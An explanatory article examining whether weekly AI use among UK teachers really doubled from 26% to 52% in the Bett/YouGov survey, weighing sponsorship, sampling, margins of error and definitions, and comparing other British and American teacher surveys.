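# Weekly AI use among UK teachers: the Bett survey's rise from 26% to 52%

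## The Bett survey, who paid for it and how it was done

The Bett survey is a yearly poll of teachers in the United Kingdom about artificial intelligence (AI) and their work. The polling company YouGov carries it out for Bett, an education technology exhibition in London. AI here mostly means chatbots and other generative tools that write text or make materials on request. In the third round, held in June 2026, 52% of teachers used AI for teaching-related tasks every week, up from 26% in 2025. Both figures appear in Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026), a post on the blog of the exhibition's Brazilian offshoot. The full report, *Working it out*, had come out in Britain on 27 August.

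The trade newspaper Schools Week carried the most detailed press account. In *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, Kenney reported that eight in ten teachers used AI for their work, 11% had never used it for teaching, and 10% had tried it once or twice. These figures add up to about 100%, so the 80% excludes teachers who only tried AI once or twice, but it probably includes those who use it a few times a term. The 80% also includes the 52% who use AI weekly, which leaves about 28% of all teachers who use it less often. Kenney put weekly use at four in ten instead of 52%, probably because the lower figure leaves out teachers who use AI daily.

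A year earlier, Bett's *AI in Education 2025* (2025) reported that 33% of teachers had never used AI in their work, three times the 2026 share. Nearly half (49%) used it at least monthly, and 8% used it daily.

Overall AI use rose a good deal, but only the weekly figure doubled, and some of the coverage confused the two. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, wrote that the 80% was twice the previous year's figure, which would have been 40%. The 2025 figure for teachers using AI more than once or twice was at least 49%, because that many used it every month, and at most 67%, because a third had never used it. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* distinguished between weekly and overall use.

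### Bett, Lenovo and YouGov

Bett takes its name from the British Educational Training and Technology Show. It runs for three days each January at the ExCeL centre in London and has sister shows in Brazil, Asia and, from 2027, the United States. Educators get in free, according to ExCeL London, while technology companies apply for space to exhibit. Bett's *Exhibitor & Sponsor Brochure* also offers them sponsorship and digital packages that run through the year.

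Companies pay Bett for contact with people who buy things for schools. Bett's *EdTech Solution Providers*, a page for prospective exhibitors, lists 14,000 education decision-makers and more than 700 exhibiting or sponsoring companies at the 2026 show, and reports that 71% of education visitors are actively looking for products. Bett's *Teaching & Learning Zone* reports that more than half of the education buyers managed a purchasing budget above $50,000. These are sales claims, but they show that Bett does better when schools want technology and when companies believe that they do.

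Lenovo, the computer manufacturer, has backed all three reports. Bett's *The Rise of AI in Education 2024* (2024) calls it the exhibition's "Global AI Partner", the 2025 report names it as sponsor, and Bett's *Working it out* (2026) is "in partnership with Lenovo". Bett commissioned the polling from YouGov each time. Near the front of the 2025 report, a statement by a Lenovo strategist links to accounts of the company's work in schools. Near the back, the founder of PromptAbility, a firm that sells assessments of people's skill with AI, argues in an opinion piece that a two-hour training session is often enough. A note states that Lenovo has no affiliation with the firm. In June 2026, Bett's *AI in education* (2026) repeated the two-hour advice, attributing it to "one contributor to the 2025 report" without mentioning what the contributor sells.

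None of this gives much reason to doubt the count. YouGov surveyed the teachers and tallied their answers, and a polling company that works for many clients with conflicting interests has a lot to lose by distorting a percentage for one of them. A client has far more say over which questions go into the survey, and nearly complete control over which answers it puts in headlines and how it words them.

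Bett's download page for the 2025 report misleadingly combines figures from two studies in one sentence. It says AI has reduced the administrative load of 34%, saving them an average of 25 minutes a week. The 34% comes from YouGov and is the share of AI users, not of all teachers, who said their workload had fallen. The 25 minutes comes from a trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, in which teachers used ChatGPT to prepare lessons. YouGov did not find that the 34% saved 25 minutes a week.

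Bett made a similar but smaller mistake when it compared its first two rounds. It wrote that the proportion of schools yet to adopt AI fell from 69% to 48%, but YouGov polled teachers, so these figures are the shares of teachers who said their school had not adopted AI. The sample could include two teachers from the same school who gave different answers.

As for the choice of questions, Illingworth complained that the published 2026 figures contain no baseline: teachers said whether AI had changed their hours, but nothing reported shows what those hours were before. That is a fair criticism, and it concerns what a client decides to ask. (Illingworth sells a course in critical AI literacy, so the critic has a product too.)

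Bett's 2026 page promotes two findings that don't flatter AI: only 35% of AI users work fewer hours, and fewer teachers than before expect to use AI more. Bett would have played down both if it had wanted only to please Lenovo. Still, the conclusion it draws from them suits its business. Duncan Verry, the exhibition's portfolio director, told Kenney that teachers had taken AI "about as far as they can on their own" and that the rest depends on decisions by other people, who are largely the school leaders and officials Bett invites to its show. The page's opening claim that AI is "part of everyday life for most teachers" is also generous, since the survey found that just over half use it weekly.

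### The three rounds

The first round, in 2024, was a weighted poll of 1,001 teachers, which found that a third were using AI at least monthly. Tes' *Teachers ‘sceptical’ of AI benefits in schools* (2024) covered it that November in a doubtful tone. The second round surveyed 1,023 teachers online in July 2025. For the third, YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers between 16 and 29 June 2026. The comparison of the last two rounds below uses shares calculated from the published numbers where Bett or Schools Week gave only a count.

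| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When | July | 16 to 29 June |
| Teachers surveyed | 1,023 | 1,033 |
| Senior leaders | 38% | 42% (429) |
| Classroom teachers | 62% | 58% (604) |
| Primary | 56% (573) | 49% (506) |
| Secondary and all-through | 44% (450) | 51% (527) |
| Used AI weekly | 26% | 52% |
| Never used AI | 33% | 11% |

Senior leaders are head teachers and other members of a school's management. All-through schools take children from primary age to the end of secondary; 41 of the 527 teachers in the 2026 cell work in one. The two rounds are close in size. Both took place near the end of the school year, so the season is unlikely to explain much of the change. The share of primary teachers fell by seven percentage points, but whether that matters depends on how YouGov weighted the answers.

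All three rounds cover the whole United Kingdom. Much official research on teachers covers England alone, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems.

### What a sample of a thousand can show

YouGov usually finds its respondents through an online panel, a large pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. They have told the company about themselves, including their job, so it can invite only the teachers. This lets a pollster reach a thousand teachers cheaply in two weeks. But people choose to join the panel, and teachers who like filling in online surveys may also be more comfortable with new software than those who don't. If so, every figure for AI use would be somewhat too high. The bias would probably be similar from one year to the next, which would make the increase more reliable than the individual percentages.

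There are also standing panels of teachers, including one run for the government. The research company Verian recruits teachers and leaders in England for this panel and sends them short surveys through the school year, according to the Department for Education's *School and college voice December 2025*.

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the known make-up of the profession. Wespieser's *AI spy* explains that Teacher Tapp, a daily survey of teachers, uses the government's census of school staff to weight its answers by gender, age, school phase, seniority and region. Suppose senior leaders make up 15% of all teachers but 42% of a sample. Each leader's answer would then count as about 0.36 of an answer, and each classroom teacher's as about 1.47.

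YouGov weighted the 2026 figures to represent UK teachers. Bett's public summaries do not list the characteristics it used, and seniority is the one to wonder about, since management is a much smaller part of any staffroom than four people in ten. The 2025 results allow a rough check. In that round 32% of senior leaders used AI weekly, against 23% of classroom teachers. Mix the two groups in the proportions of the table and the result is

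0.38 × 32% + 0.62 × 23% = 26.4%,

which matches the published 26%. With leaders at 15% it would have been about 24%. Even with generous allowance for rounding, leaders must have counted for more than a fifth of the total to produce 26%. So the 2025 headline seems to lean towards management, by something like two points. If YouGov handled 2026 in the same way, that headline leans too, and the comparison between the years suffers little unless leaders pulled far ahead of their staff in the meantime.

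Then there is plain luck. A different thousand teachers would have given slightly different answers, and the margin of error is the range that this kind of chance could explain. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is 3.0 percentage points for the 52% of 1,033 teachers, a range of 49% to 55%, and 2.7 points for the 26% of 1,023, a range of roughly 23% to 29%. Weighting widens both margins a little because the result then depends more heavily on fewer people. The formula also assumes that every teacher had an equal chance of being in the sample, which is not true of a panel that people choose to join, so these margins are best treated as minimums. The two ranges are still twenty points apart, too far for chance to explain the gap.

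Estimates for smaller groups within the sample are less certain. The clearest divide that Bett published is by age, with 87% of teachers under 35 using AI for teaching-related tasks, compared with 62% of those over 55. If the survey reached 150 teachers over 55, which is a rough guess, the margin of error on the 62% would be about eight points, well below the 25-point gap between the groups. Even in the older group, most teachers use AI at least occasionally.

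Bett's comparisons of government-funded state schools and fee-charging independent schools need the same care. Independent schools employ a minority of UK teachers, so a sample of 1,033 that mirrors the profession includes few teachers from those schools. A wide gap between the two sectors, like the one Bett found in training, can still be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

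## Whether weekly use really doubled

The margins of error around 26% and 52% are far too small to explain the gap between them, but the actual rise could be somewhat smaller or larger than a doubling. Calculating by how much requires a formula for the margin of error of the change itself.

### What chance allows

Two samples can miss the truth in opposite directions, so the change between them is less certain than either figure alone. For independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

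1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/1,023 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,033) = 0.041,

or 4.1 percentage points. Weekly use rose by 26 points, give or take about 4, so the rise is six times its own margin.

"Doubled" describes a ratio, and a ratio needs its own calculation. The 26% is the number being divided by, so a small error in it matters more than an equal error in the 52%. Statisticians usually work out the margin on a logarithmic scale:

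1.96 × √(0.74/(0.26 × 1,023) + 0.48/(0.52 × 1,033)) = 0.119.

A logarithm of 0.119 corresponds to a factor of about 1.13, and dividing and multiplying 2.0 by that factor gives a range of 1.78 to 2.25. Rounding in the published percentages adds a little more uncertainty, since the unrounded ratio could be as low as 1.94 (26.5% to 51.5%) or as high as 2.06 (25.5% to 52.5%).

Weighting widens the range further because it reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. If senior leaders make up 15% of the profession and YouGov fully corrected for that, the effective sample size would be about 800 for the 1,033 answers from 2026 and about 835 for the 1,023 from 2025. Corrections for age or region would reduce it too. If weighting made each effective sample a third smaller than the actual one, a fairly heavy loss, the margin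 on the rise would grow from 4 points to 5, and the ratio could lie anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3.

So if the two percentages measure the same thing, weekly use roughly doubled. It is less clear that they do.

### What the 26% counted

For 2025, Bett published four figures on how often teachers used AI: 49% monthly, 26% weekly, 8% daily and 33% never. They add up to 116%, so at least one group must contain another. The text gives the 49% as "at least monthly", so it includes the weekly and daily users. Nothing in the text shows whether the 26% includes the daily users.

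If it does, the categories are cumulative, and the 8% who used AI daily are part of the 26%. If it doesn't, the weekly and daily groups are separate, and 26% + 8% = 34% of teachers used AI at least once a week. Splitting the sample so that each teacher appears once gives these results:

| Use in 2025 | Cumulative reading | Separate reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 8% | 8% |
| Weekly but not daily | 18% | 26% |
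| Monthly but not weekly | 23% | 15% |
| Less than monthly | 18% | 18% |
| Never | 33% | 33% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

Both columns add up, so the arithmetic doesn't show which reading is right. On the cumulative reading, weekly use doubled from 26% to 52%. On the separate reading, it grew by about half, from 34% to 52%, assuming that the 2026 figure includes daily users. Allowing for chance, the true ratio on the separate reading could be about 1.7 rather than 1.5, but not 2.

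The cumulative reading is more likely. The 49% has to be cumulative, and switching to separate groups for the next figure would be odd. A year later, Bett also presented the 26% alongside the 52%, and YouGov, which had the answers from both rounds, could have noticed a mismatch.

Still, mismatches of this kind happen easily. A pollster's tables usually list each answer on its own row, followed by a few rows of totals. A chart designer could have taken the monthly figure from a row of totals and the other two from the rows for single answers. Bett has been careless with percentages before, when it turned a share of teachers into a share of schools. Press coverage at the time doesn't settle the question, since Tes's report that 26% used AI "on a weekly basis" and 8% "every day" fits either reading.

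### Schools Week's "four in ten"

Kenney reported that four in ten teachers used AI weekly in 2026. That is consistent with Bett's 52% if 40% used it weekly but not daily and another 12% used it daily. This is an inference, since Bett's public summaries contain no daily figure for 2026. But Kenney's article defines regular users as those who use AI "daily or weekly", which suggests that YouGov offered daily and weekly as separate answers. "Four in ten" could be a rounded 38% or 42%, so daily use would be between 10% and 14%, up from 8%.

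Kenney added that the four in ten was double the previous year's figure, which is weak evidence for the cumulative reading of the 2025 results. On that reading, the share using AI weekly but not daily rose from 18% to 40%, slightly more than double. On the separate reading, it rose from 26% to 40%, well short of double. The evidence is weak because Kenney may have taken "double" from Bett's announcement and the four in ten from a chart without comparing them.

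The gap between 52% and four in ten could also arise if the 52% is a share of AI users and not of all teachers, which would be worse for Bett. Many of the 2026 results are shares of AI users, such as the 76% who make lesson resources with AI. Weekly users would then be 52% of the 80% who use AI, or about 42% of all teachers. The post that contains the 52% is imprecise about which group its percentages refer to. It describes 16% as the share getting yearly training "among those who receive training", while Kenney reported the same 16% as a share of everyone surveyed.

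That explanation is possible but less likely. The post's sentence on weekly use does not limit the figure to AI users. A loose translation on the Brazilian blog also could not be the only error, because Bett's *The state of AI in education 2026* (2026), the British download page, and Government Technology both report a doubling, though neither gives the level of weekly use. The true figure could be 42% only if someone compared a share of users with a share of all teachers in the original analysis.

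The possible combinations give quite different increases:

| What the published figures mean | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cover all teachers and include daily users | 26% | 52% | 2.0 |
| The 52% is a share of AI users | 26% | 42% | 1.6 |
| The 26% leaves out daily users | 34% | 52% | 1.5 |
| The 26% leaves out daily users and the 52% is a share of AI users | 34% | 42% | 1.2 |

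The bottom row is correct only if two separate mistakes were made, and even then weekly use would have risen by about 8 points, with a margin of error of 4 points. YouGov's row for daily use in 2026 would resolve most of the uncertainty. A figure near 12% of all teachers would reconcile Kenney with Bett, and YouGov's row for weekly use in 2025 would show either 18% or 26%.

The word "regularly" has added to the confusion. In 2025 Bett applied it to teachers who used AI at least monthly, and in 2026 Kenney applied it to those who used it daily or weekly. Illingworth used it for the whole 80%. Both Illingworth and TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* wrongly apply the doubling to that figure. Overall use, leaving out people who had tried AI only once or twice, grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6.

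### Whether the sample changed

Senior leaders used AI more than classroom teachers in 2025, and they formed a larger part of the 2026 sample: 41.5%, up from 38%. If YouGov left those proportions alone, the extra leaders pushed the headline up slightly. The effect is the change in their share multiplied by the gap in weekly use between the two groups:

(0.415 − 0.38) × (32 − 23) = 0.3 percentage points.

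The gap may have grown since 2025. Even if it had reached 20 points, the extra leaders would add only 0.7.

A change in the weighting could matter more, but it would strengthen Bett's claim. If YouGov corrected for the surplus of leaders only in 2026, the 52% should be compared with about 24%, and weekly use would have slightly more than doubled.

The same method works for primary teachers, whose share of the sample fell from 56% to 49%. Bett's summaries do not break weekly use down by school phase, but the shift is too small to matter much. Each ten-point gap in weekly use between primary and secondary teachers would change the headline figure by 0.7 points, so primary teachers would have to trail by 57 points for the shift to add 4 points. Research Schools Network's *Can AI save us time and reduce workload* instead lists primary teachers, along with English teachers, as the most likely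 to have used AI in the past week. If that is also true of YouGov's respondents, the smaller primary share slightly lowered the 2026 figure.

Age has a stronger link with AI use, so a younger sample would make more difference. In 2026, the gap in use of any frequency between teachers under 35 and those over 55 was 25 points. If teachers under 35 replaced over-55s who made up a tenth of the sample, overall use would rise by 2.5 points. Pollsters nearly always weight by age, which would remove most of that increase, and a shift that large between two rounds on the same panel would be surprising anyway.

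### What teachers mean by weekly use

Both rounds of the survey rely on teachers' own reports of their AI use. If teachers made the same mistakes each time, the comparison might still be valid. A change between rounds in how they understood the question or how candidly they answered it would be a bigger problem.

The software teachers use has changed. Wespieser (2026) reported in *From novelty to normal* that four in five teachers use Outlook and more than one in five use Gmail, and that most schools therefore work within Microsoft or Google systems that now come with AI features. Some of the resulting growth is real, because a teacher with a chatbot one click away will probably use it more. But some may reflect a change in what teachers count as using AI. A teacher who reads an automatic summary of an email thread, or accepts a suggested reply, may count that as using AI now but might not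 have in 2025.

For relabelling to account for enough of the rise to bring the ratio down from 2.0 to 1.5, true weekly use in 2026 would have to be 39%. The other 13% of teachers, a quarter of all the weekly users, would then have used nothing beyond features like these. That is hard to believe given the tasks that teachers reported. Three-quarters of AI users, or about 61% of all teachers, make plans, worksheets or other lesson resources with AI, and people generally know when they are asking a chatbot for a worksheet. They may not all do it every week, but there are enough deliberate users to make up the 52%.

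Asking about weekly use is at least more exact than some alternatives. Wespieser reported that Teacher Tapp asked teachers in 2024 which AI tools they had "used or experimented with", so teachers who had tried a tool only once could be counted. Langreo (2026), in the American newspaper Education Week, described a survey that counted teachers who used AI "a little", "some" or "a lot". Two teachers with identical habits could choose different answers, and a teacher's idea of "a little" could change as colleagues used AI more.

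Weekly use can still mean using AI only once a week. By autumn 2025 a majority of teachers on Teacher Tapp's panel reported using AI weekly, but only 14% had used it to plan their most recent lesson. Both findings can be true. A teacher who gives twenty lessons a week and plans one of them with AI is a weekly user, but if asked whether they used AI to plan their most recent lesson, they would say no 19 times out of 20.

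The number of weekly users can also double without the amount of use doubling. On the cumulative reading, 23% of teachers in 2025 used AI monthly but not weekly, and many of them may have needed only one or two more sessions a month to count as weekly users. That summer, 68% of teachers expected to use AI more over the coming year, though only 15% expected a significant increase.

### Memory and candour

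People asked how often they do something rarely count the occasions. They think of a few recent ones and guess a rate, or they pick the answer that fits how they see themselves. They also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, an error survey researchers call telescoping. A teacher who was impressed by ChatGPT one evening three weeks ago may remember using it last week. Asking about the latest lesson avoids most of these errors, because teachers have only one occasion to recall.

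Such errors inflate or deflate a single year's figure, but they need not create a false doubling. Suppose that in both years one in ten weekly users wrongly gave a lower frequency and one in ten of everyone else wrongly said weekly. The survey result would then be

reported share = 0.1 + 0.8 × true share.

If 10% of weekly users and 10% of other teachers answered wrongly in both surveys, a reported 26% would mean a true share of 20%, and a reported 52% would mean 52.5%. Weekly use would then have grown by a factor of 2.6, more than the survey shows, because these errors pull both results towards 50%.

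The more serious worry is that teachers may well have become more candid about using AI. *Secondary school teachers' use of AI* (2024), a report by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, covered 5,298 secondary teachers and noted that ChatGPT had quickly gained a negative reputation, often as a way to "cheat at homework". A teacher who worries about pupils cheating with a chatbot might prefer not to mention using one to write the worksheet. If a fifth of weekly users hid their use in 2025 and nobody did in 2026, true use rose from 32.5% to 52%, a factor of 1.6. For candour to explain the entire increase, half of the weekly users in 2025 would have had to hide their use.

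Teachers are unlikely to have become much more candid about using AI between the two surveys, for two reasons. The survey was online, and people tend to be franker online than with an interviewer, particularly when their employer won't see the answers. Also, 44% of teachers said in 2025 that using AI for core teaching tasks felt like "cheating", and 45% said so in 2026. If embarrassment led many teachers to hide their AI use in 2025, it should have led about as many to hide it a year later. The comparison isn't perfect, because a teacher can still feel guilty about using AI but admit it more readily once all their colleagues use it.

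Teachers may also feel pressure to overstate their use. As schools adopt AI, a teacher who uses it only now and then may answer "weekly" to avoid looking behind the times. Neither survey round provides a way to measure this.

### How firm each claim is

The evidence that AI use rose is about as strong as a survey like this can provide. The best evidence is separate from the weekly figures: the share of teachers who had never used AI fell from 33% to 11%, a drop of 22 points with a margin of error of about 3.5. The 2026 survey had a separate answer for people who had tried AI once or twice. If the 2025 survey lacked one, some of those people may have answered "never". Counting everyone who chose that answer in 2026 as a never-user raises the 2026 share to 21%, but the drop is still 12 points, three times its margin of error.

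Weekly use probably doubled, but this assumes that the 26% includes daily users and the 52% covers all teachers. Teacher Tapp also found, within months of Bett's 2025 survey, that most teachers used AI weekly, which makes the 26% look low. The two surveys used different panels, so this is weak evidence, but if the 26% is too low, the increase is exaggerated. A safer claim is that weekly use rose by half or more.

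The claim that half of teachers use AI weekly depends only on the 2026 round, so confusion about 2025 doesn't affect it. The figure could be a few points too high if the panel attracts people who are comfortable with software. Wespieser reports that Teacher Tapp's results are very similar to those of surveys that choose teachers at random, which is some reassurance about volunteer panels, though not about YouGov's in particular. Even with a perfectly random sample, "about half" would be a better description than "most", because if exactly half of UK teachers used AI every week, a sample of 1,033 would still produce a figure of 52% or higher about one time in ten.

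## What other surveys of teachers found

British teachers have answered three other large surveys about AI since November 2025, and American teachers have answered many similar ones. Nearly all found steep growth. The reported share of teachers using AI ranges from about half to almost nine in ten, largely because some pollsters counted anyone who had ever tried it and others counted only weekly users. The findings also differ on when the growth happened and whether it has stopped.

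### Teacher Tapp, the NEU and Pearson

Teacher Tapp asks more than 10,000 teachers in England three multiple-choice questions a day through a phone app. In November and December 2025, between 8,000 and 10,000 of them answered questions about AI. Wespieser, who works for Teacher Tapp, reports that a majority used it weekly to support schoolwork but gives no exact percentage. Another 12% had never used it, and the sample is large enough that the margin of error on that figure is below one point. The share who had never used it was 28% in special schools and alternative provision, which teaches children who can't attend a mainstream school, and 8% among teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds.

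The National Education Union (NEU) surveyed its members online from 5 to 16 February 2026. NEU's *State of education* reports that 76% of teachers in English state schools use AI tools for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier. The union gives the sample as 9,408 teachers in its main text and 10,311 in a note at the end. Either sample is large enough that random error would be small, and the union weighted the answers to match the government's census of school staff.

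The phrase "day-to-day work" overstates what the NEU's question measured. The union gave members a list of tasks and asked which ones they used AI for. The 76% are the teachers who ticked at least one, and the other 24% chose "none of the above". A teacher who had made a single worksheet with a chatbot last term could truthfully tick "resource creation", as could one who makes five a week. The question could also undercount users, because someone who uses AI only for a task missing from the list would count as a non-user. The 76% is comparable with Bett's 80% for overall use, not its 52% for weekly use.

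The NEU's result is especially useful because the union has no product to sell and no obvious reason to exaggerate how many of its members use AI. It wants the government to regulate AI in schools, and it used the same release to publicise that only 14% of its teachers supported official plans for AI tutors. Teachers who answer a union survey may hold stronger views than those who don't, but they could be enthusiasts as easily as opponents.

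Pearson sells qualifications and teaching materials, so its commercial interest is closer to Bett's. In 2026 it surveyed more than 11,000 teachers and tutors, some of them in colleges. Among the schoolteachers, 12% said they did not use AI in their role, down from 20% the year before, according to FE News' *Teacher confidence in AI grows, but call for more training* (2026), which was based on the company's announcement.

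The three organisations each defined a non-user differently, but all found that the share of non-users fell by at least two-fifths within a year. It fell from 47% to 24% in the NEU's survey and from 20% to 12% in Pearson's. In Bett's, the share of teachers who had never used AI fell from 33% to 11%.

### Why Teacher Tapp found twice as much weekly use as Bett

Bett put weekly AI use among UK teachers at 26% in July 2025. Four or five months later, Teacher Tapp found that a majority of teachers used AI weekly. Either weekly use roughly doubled in one autumn or the two surveys were measuring different things.

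Teacher Tapp covers England and Bett covers the whole United Kingdom, but this doesn't explain the gap between their results, because England employs more than four in five UK teachers. Even if nobody in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland used AI weekly, a majority in England would put the UK figure above 40%.

A more helpful Teacher Tapp reading comes from about November 2024, when 34% of its teachers had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT in the past week, as Wespieser reported in an earlier article. Bett found a lower figure, 26%, some eight months later, and no survey suggests that British teachers' use of AI fell in between. So at least eight points of the gap must come from differences between the surveys. If Teacher Tapp's figure had then risen in a straight line to 50% in late November 2025, it would have been about 44% in July, 18 points above Bett's.

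Part of this difference probably comes from the wording. A question about the past week also catches occasional users who happened to use AI that week. Someone who uses it once a month has about a one in four chance of having done so in any given week, and someone who uses it twice a month has about one chance in two. On the more likely reading of Bett's 2025 figures, 26% of teachers used AI weekly and another 23% monthly but not weekly. Asked about the past week, the same teachers would have produced a figure between

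26% + ¼ × 23% = 32% and 26% + ½ × 23% = 38%.

Teacher Tapp's 34% falls inside that range. It may also include private use. In spring 2023, Teacher Tapp found that only about half of the teachers using ChatGPT used it to help with their school work. If that proportion had risen to three-quarters by late 2024, the 34% would fall to about 26% for work alone.

The November 2024 figure is therefore fairly easy to reconcile with Bett's. The later Teacher Tapp result is harder, because by then its questions covered schoolwork and how often teachers used AI, much as Bett's had. If regular weekly use in Teacher Tapp's panel was about 26% in November 2024, steady growth to 50% a year later would have put it at 41% in July 2025, still 15 points above Bett's figure. The gap disappears entirely only if use stayed flat for those eight months and then rose sharply after the summer holidays.

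The figures for teachers who had never used AI make such a sudden change look doubtful. Bett's figure was 33% in July, and Teacher Tapp's was 12% in November and December. If both were accurate for the whole profession, nearly two-thirds of the teachers who had never used AI tried it within about five months, including August, and almost no others had tried it by the following June, when Bett found 11%. Pearson's figure of 20% for 2025 also suggests that Bett's July survey included too many non-users.

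On the other hand, the NEU's figures fit Bett's well, so Bett's first figure should not be treated as a freak result. A straight line between the union's two surveys gives about 37% non-users in July 2025. In Bett's first survey, 33% had never used AI, and an unknown number had tried it once or twice and stopped. The 2026 figures are also close, with 24% non-users in the NEU's February survey and about 21% in Bett's June survey, where the 21% includes those who had tried AI only once or twice.

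Differences between the panels probably explain much of the remaining gap. Teacher Tapp's members answer questions on a phone app every day, so they may be more comfortable with new software than YouGov's panel. "Schoolwork" is also a slightly wider term than Bett's "teaching-related tasks", so a teacher who uses AI only for letters to parents might say yes to Teacher Tapp and no to YouGov.

It is also unclear whether Bett's 26% included daily users. If it didn't, Bett's true weekly figure for July 2025 was 34%, and the gap between it and Teacher Tapp's majority shrinks from at least 24 points to at least 16. The gap between the surveys is slight evidence that the 26% left out daily users, but the reasons for thinking it included them are stronger.

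The most likely explanation is that AI use rose quickly in the second half of 2025 and that teachers on Teacher Tapp's panel already used it more than those on YouGov's. Bett's comparison of its own two years is unreliable only if its 2025 figure was unusually low. Two findings suggest it might have been. Teacher Tapp and Pearson both found far fewer non-users that year, and Bett's 2026 figure for weekly use is very close to Teacher Tapp's from the winter before.

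### American surveys

The United States has surveys of AI use that choose teachers at random, which Britain mostly lacks. RAND, a non-profit research institute, randomly invites American teachers to join a standing panel, so enthusiasts can't put themselves forward, though anyone invited can decline. RAND found that a quarter of the panel's English, maths and science teachers used AI for planning lessons or teaching in the 2023–24 school year. By spring 2025 the share was 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

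The polling company Gallup used the same panel for a study funded by the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that supports school reform. Between 18 March and 11 April 2025, Gallup asked 2,232 public school teachers about nine kinds of work task. Across these tasks, 32% used AI at least weekly, 28% used it less often and 40% did not use it at all, according to a press release from the Walton Family Foundation (2025).

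Malek Ash and Senseman repeated those numbers in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, writing that six in ten teachers use AI and three in ten use it at least weekly. Their article is about a survey from February and March 2026, but these figures come from the 2025 poll, which they cite as "prior research".

In October 2026, Gallup reported that 59% of educators had used AI tools during the 2025–26 school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). The poll reached 1,952 people between 28 July and 14 August, according to a post by an education consultant (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). Use was highest among educators in their forties (67%) and lowest among those aged 60 and over (46%). In Bett's survey, by contrast, teachers under 35 used AI most.

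Gallup found 60% in one school year and 59% in the next. The margin of error on that change is about 3 points before allowing for weighting, so the results are consistent with a small rise but not with growth close to the previous year's. The two surveys are only loosely comparable because Gallup switched from RAND's panel to its own and from teachers to "educators". The second survey also counted adaptive learning systems, which adjust exercises to each pupil and need not involve generative AI. That wider definition should have raised the second figure, so it can't explain the lack of growth.

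Education Week's research centre found the same pattern. In *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*, Langreo (2026) reported that 34% of teachers used AI at least "a little" in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Experts Langreo interviewed attributed the 2025 increase to training, AI features in software teachers already had, and heavy workloads. Half of teachers had attended at least one training session on AI by autumn 2025, up from 29% in early 2024. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that use had held steady over the previous year.

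The 2025 results may partly explain why use levelled off. That year 61% of teachers used AI, while 21% had never used it and did not plan to. Only the remaining 18% might have been open to starting or returning, so use could not have risen above 79% unless some of the 21% changed their minds. This can't be the whole explanation, because use levelled off well below 79%. The causes that the experts gave for the earlier growth have not obviously reversed either, since the software still has AI built in and teachers are still busy.

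Education Week's figure can also stay flat while many teachers change how much they use AI. A teacher who goes from using AI "a little" to "a lot" was already in the 61% and stays there. Neither this figure nor Gallup's yearly one would rise if occasional users became weekly users, which is the change Bett's headline describes.

### Whether American weekly use rose too

The best American evidence on weekly use since Gallup's 32% comes from Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll for the public radio network NPR. Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers between 27 April and 5 May 2026, using a panel recruited at random. It found that 62% had used AI to help with their work. It also asked on how many days of an average school week they used AI for lesson planning or other preparation and administration:

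| Days per week | Share of teachers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 8% |
| No answer | 2% |

In total, 53% of teachers gave an answer between one and five days, close to the 52% in the Bett survey. That survey took place seven weeks later and asked about much the same kind of work. The margin of error is 5 points, because weighting cut the effective sample size from 545 to about 390.

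Weekly use among American teachers appears to have risen from 32% in spring 2025 (Gallup) to 53% in spring 2026 (Ipsos), a factor of about 1.7. But the Ipsos question may have inflated the second figure. Teachers had to give a whole number of days per week, so someone who used AI twice a month had to choose between zero and one. The results suggest that many rounded up. Only 9% of teachers had used AI for work but did not report at least one day a week, whereas 28% in Gallup's poll used it less than weekly.

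Weekly use was between 31% and 53%, depending on how many of the teachers who answered "one day" were occasional users rounding up. If all of them were, only the 31% who reported two days or more would count, and there would have been no growth since Gallup's poll. Both extremes are unlikely. If half of the one-day group were weekly users, the figure would be 42%, ten points higher than the year before. American teachers probably did begin using AI more often while the number of users stayed the same, but a doubling like Bett's would require 64%, which is more than the share of teachers who had ever used it.

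### Why the percentages differ so much

Three American surveys for the 2024–25 school year produced different figures depending on what they asked. RAND found that 53% of teachers used AI for planning or teaching. Gallup found that 60% used it for at least one of nine work tasks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, found that 85% had used AI during the year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

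RAND and Gallup recruited from the same panel in the same spring, so differences in who joins can't explain the seven-point gap between them. The gap must come mainly from the longer list of tasks and from the subjects, since RAND's figure covers only English, maths and science. The jump from 60% to 85% is harder to explain, but a question about any use of AI probably picks up teachers who have only asked a chatbot for recipes or holiday plans. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey of 1,019 educators that IBM commissioned in July 2026, has a similar figure, with 84% reporting experience with AI tools, not necessarily for teaching. A few weeks earlier, Ipsos had put use for work at 62%. Asking about any use instead of use for work appears to add more than 20 points.

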